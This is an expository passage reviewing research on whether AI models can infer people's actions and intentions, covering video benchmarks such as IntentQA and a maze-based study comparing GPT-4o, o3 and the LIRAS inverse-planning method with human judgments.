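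Models must also connect each action with the right person before they can say why that person did it. *ActionLens*, published in 2026, tests whether models can tell what each of two people in a video is doing. Thirteen of 16 models chose the other person's action more often than chance, and the best open model scored 25 points below people. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 15 to 33 points in the five models tested this way, so they were using the video but often attaching the actions they saw to the wrong person.

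### Asking why

Most of these tests are about what someone is doing. In *IntentQA*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) test for the goal behind the action, using 16,297 questions on 4,303 everyday videos. They selected videos in which similar physical actions serve different purposes. For example, one person points at a screen to direct a child's attention, while another points to distract children and win a game. Both the scene and the details of the movement vary between videos, so the test does not separate these two sources of evidence about the goal.

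The answer options are informative by themselves. Without video, GPT-4 answered 54.6% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. With captions and a video model's suggestions, it answered 64.8% correctly, while people scored 78.5%.

Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, later trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on IntentQA's training questions, and it scored 85.2% on the test, above the human score. This doesn't show that the model understands intentions better than people do, because it was trained on thousands of questions from the same source, and some of its success may come from patterns in the answer options.

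Rahimi and colleagues also removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions. They had one model propose possible goals and another choose among them, which follows the logic of inverse planning. On the test questions, these answers matched the reference answers slightly less well than those of a Qwen3-VL model with no extra training, on all four of their measures. Some of these measures give higher scores to answers that use the same words as the reference, so good answers in different words may score too low. Even so, choosing the right intention from a list is clearly easier than coming up with it.

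Li and colleagues tested the effect of small wording changes by replacing one wrong option with a near copy of the right one. When the copy used a similar verb, the GPT-4 system's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.7%, and people's fell from 78.5% to 76.2%. But some of the copies are hardly wrong. For example, when a girl puts her hands on the floor before she stands up, "support herself" is counted as the right answer and "balance herself" as a wrong one.

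The copies can also raise accuracy. When they differed from the right answer only in gender, as in "his lap" and "her lap", GPT-4 without video improved from 54.6% to 57.1%, probably because two nearly identical options suggest that one of them is correct.

### The same steps under different rules

Language models have had similar trouble with stories about what people think. In 2023 Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to standard theory-of-mind tests made the models fail. A model that has memorised a familiar story may rely on the story's usual context and miss the detail that changes the answer.

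In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed observers a player walking through a maze towards one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and asked them to rate how likely each gem was to be the goal. They kept the pictures of the player's movement the same across versions and changed only a written rule. In the basic version, the rule is that a key opens one door of its own colour.

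In one maze, the player passes up a nearby blue key and heads for a more distant one. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have taken the nearer key. If keys are reusable, the distant key opens both doors on the way to A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. OpenAI's o3 instead rated the two gems about equally likely when keys worked only once and favoured B when they were reusable.

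The table shows how closely each model's ratings correlated with people's. The last column shows how well one half of the participants predicted the other half, which is about the best any model could be expected to do.

| Rule | GPT-4o | o3 | Hybrid method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys of its colour | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
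| One key opens every door of its colour | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One key opens one door of another colour | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o did badly whenever the rule was unusual. The newer o3 had clear trouble only with reusable keys, and even that result is imprecise because each new rule had just 16 mazes. The improvement suggests that such failures are not permanent, and o3 is well behind the best models of late 2026. A high average could still hide a rule that a model handles badly, so tests of newer models should also keep the movement fixed and vary the rules.

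### A language model that writes the model

The hybrid method in the table, called LIRAS, uses a language model to describe the situation but not to infer the goal. It works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small vision-language model, reads the instructions and writes a formal description of the environment in a planning language. This specifies the types of object and what each action does.
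2. It writes a model of the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and, where relevant, what its actions cost.
3. It examines the pictures one grid square at a time and converts them into the same planning language. The program then works out which actions the agent took.
4. A separate program uses inverse planning to infer the agent's goal or beliefs.

A change in the written rule now has the same effect as a wall in the corridor example. It changes how favorable each route is, which changes the likelihoods.

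Ying and colleagues also tested LIRAS on two older experiments. For the student looking for a food truck, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for o3. In the other experiment, an astronaut crossed different kinds of terrain to collect packages. LIRAS was much better than o3 at judging how much the astronaut valued the packages (0.87 against 0.33), but slightly worse at judging the difficulty of the terrain (0.75 against 0.80).

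To test whether the Bayesian step mattered, the researchers gave the finished descriptions back to Gemini and asked it for the answer directly. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.45 for reusable keys, and from 0.74 to −0.11 for keys that open doors of another colour. Gemini therefore could not reliably work out what the descriptions implied.

However, the inference is reliable only if the description is accurate. The system rejects code that doesn't run and tries again, but code that runs can still describe the scene wrongly. If Gemini wrote that keys work once when they are reusable, the last step would strongly favour gem B. The researchers reduced this risk by stating the available actions and the size of the grid in the instructions. LIRAS depends on explicit rules that people usually don't need to be told, such as that an agent can't walk through buildings. It also reads pictures square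 by square, which works for a maze but not for a kitchen.

LIRAS assigns the same prior probability to every goal on its list. Context can therefore change which actions are expected under each goal, but not the goal's prior probability. At a messy tea table, the method would start by treating drinking and clearing up as equally likely. A language model could probably supply better priors, but if it misinterpreted the scene, the mistake could distort both the prior and the likelihood.
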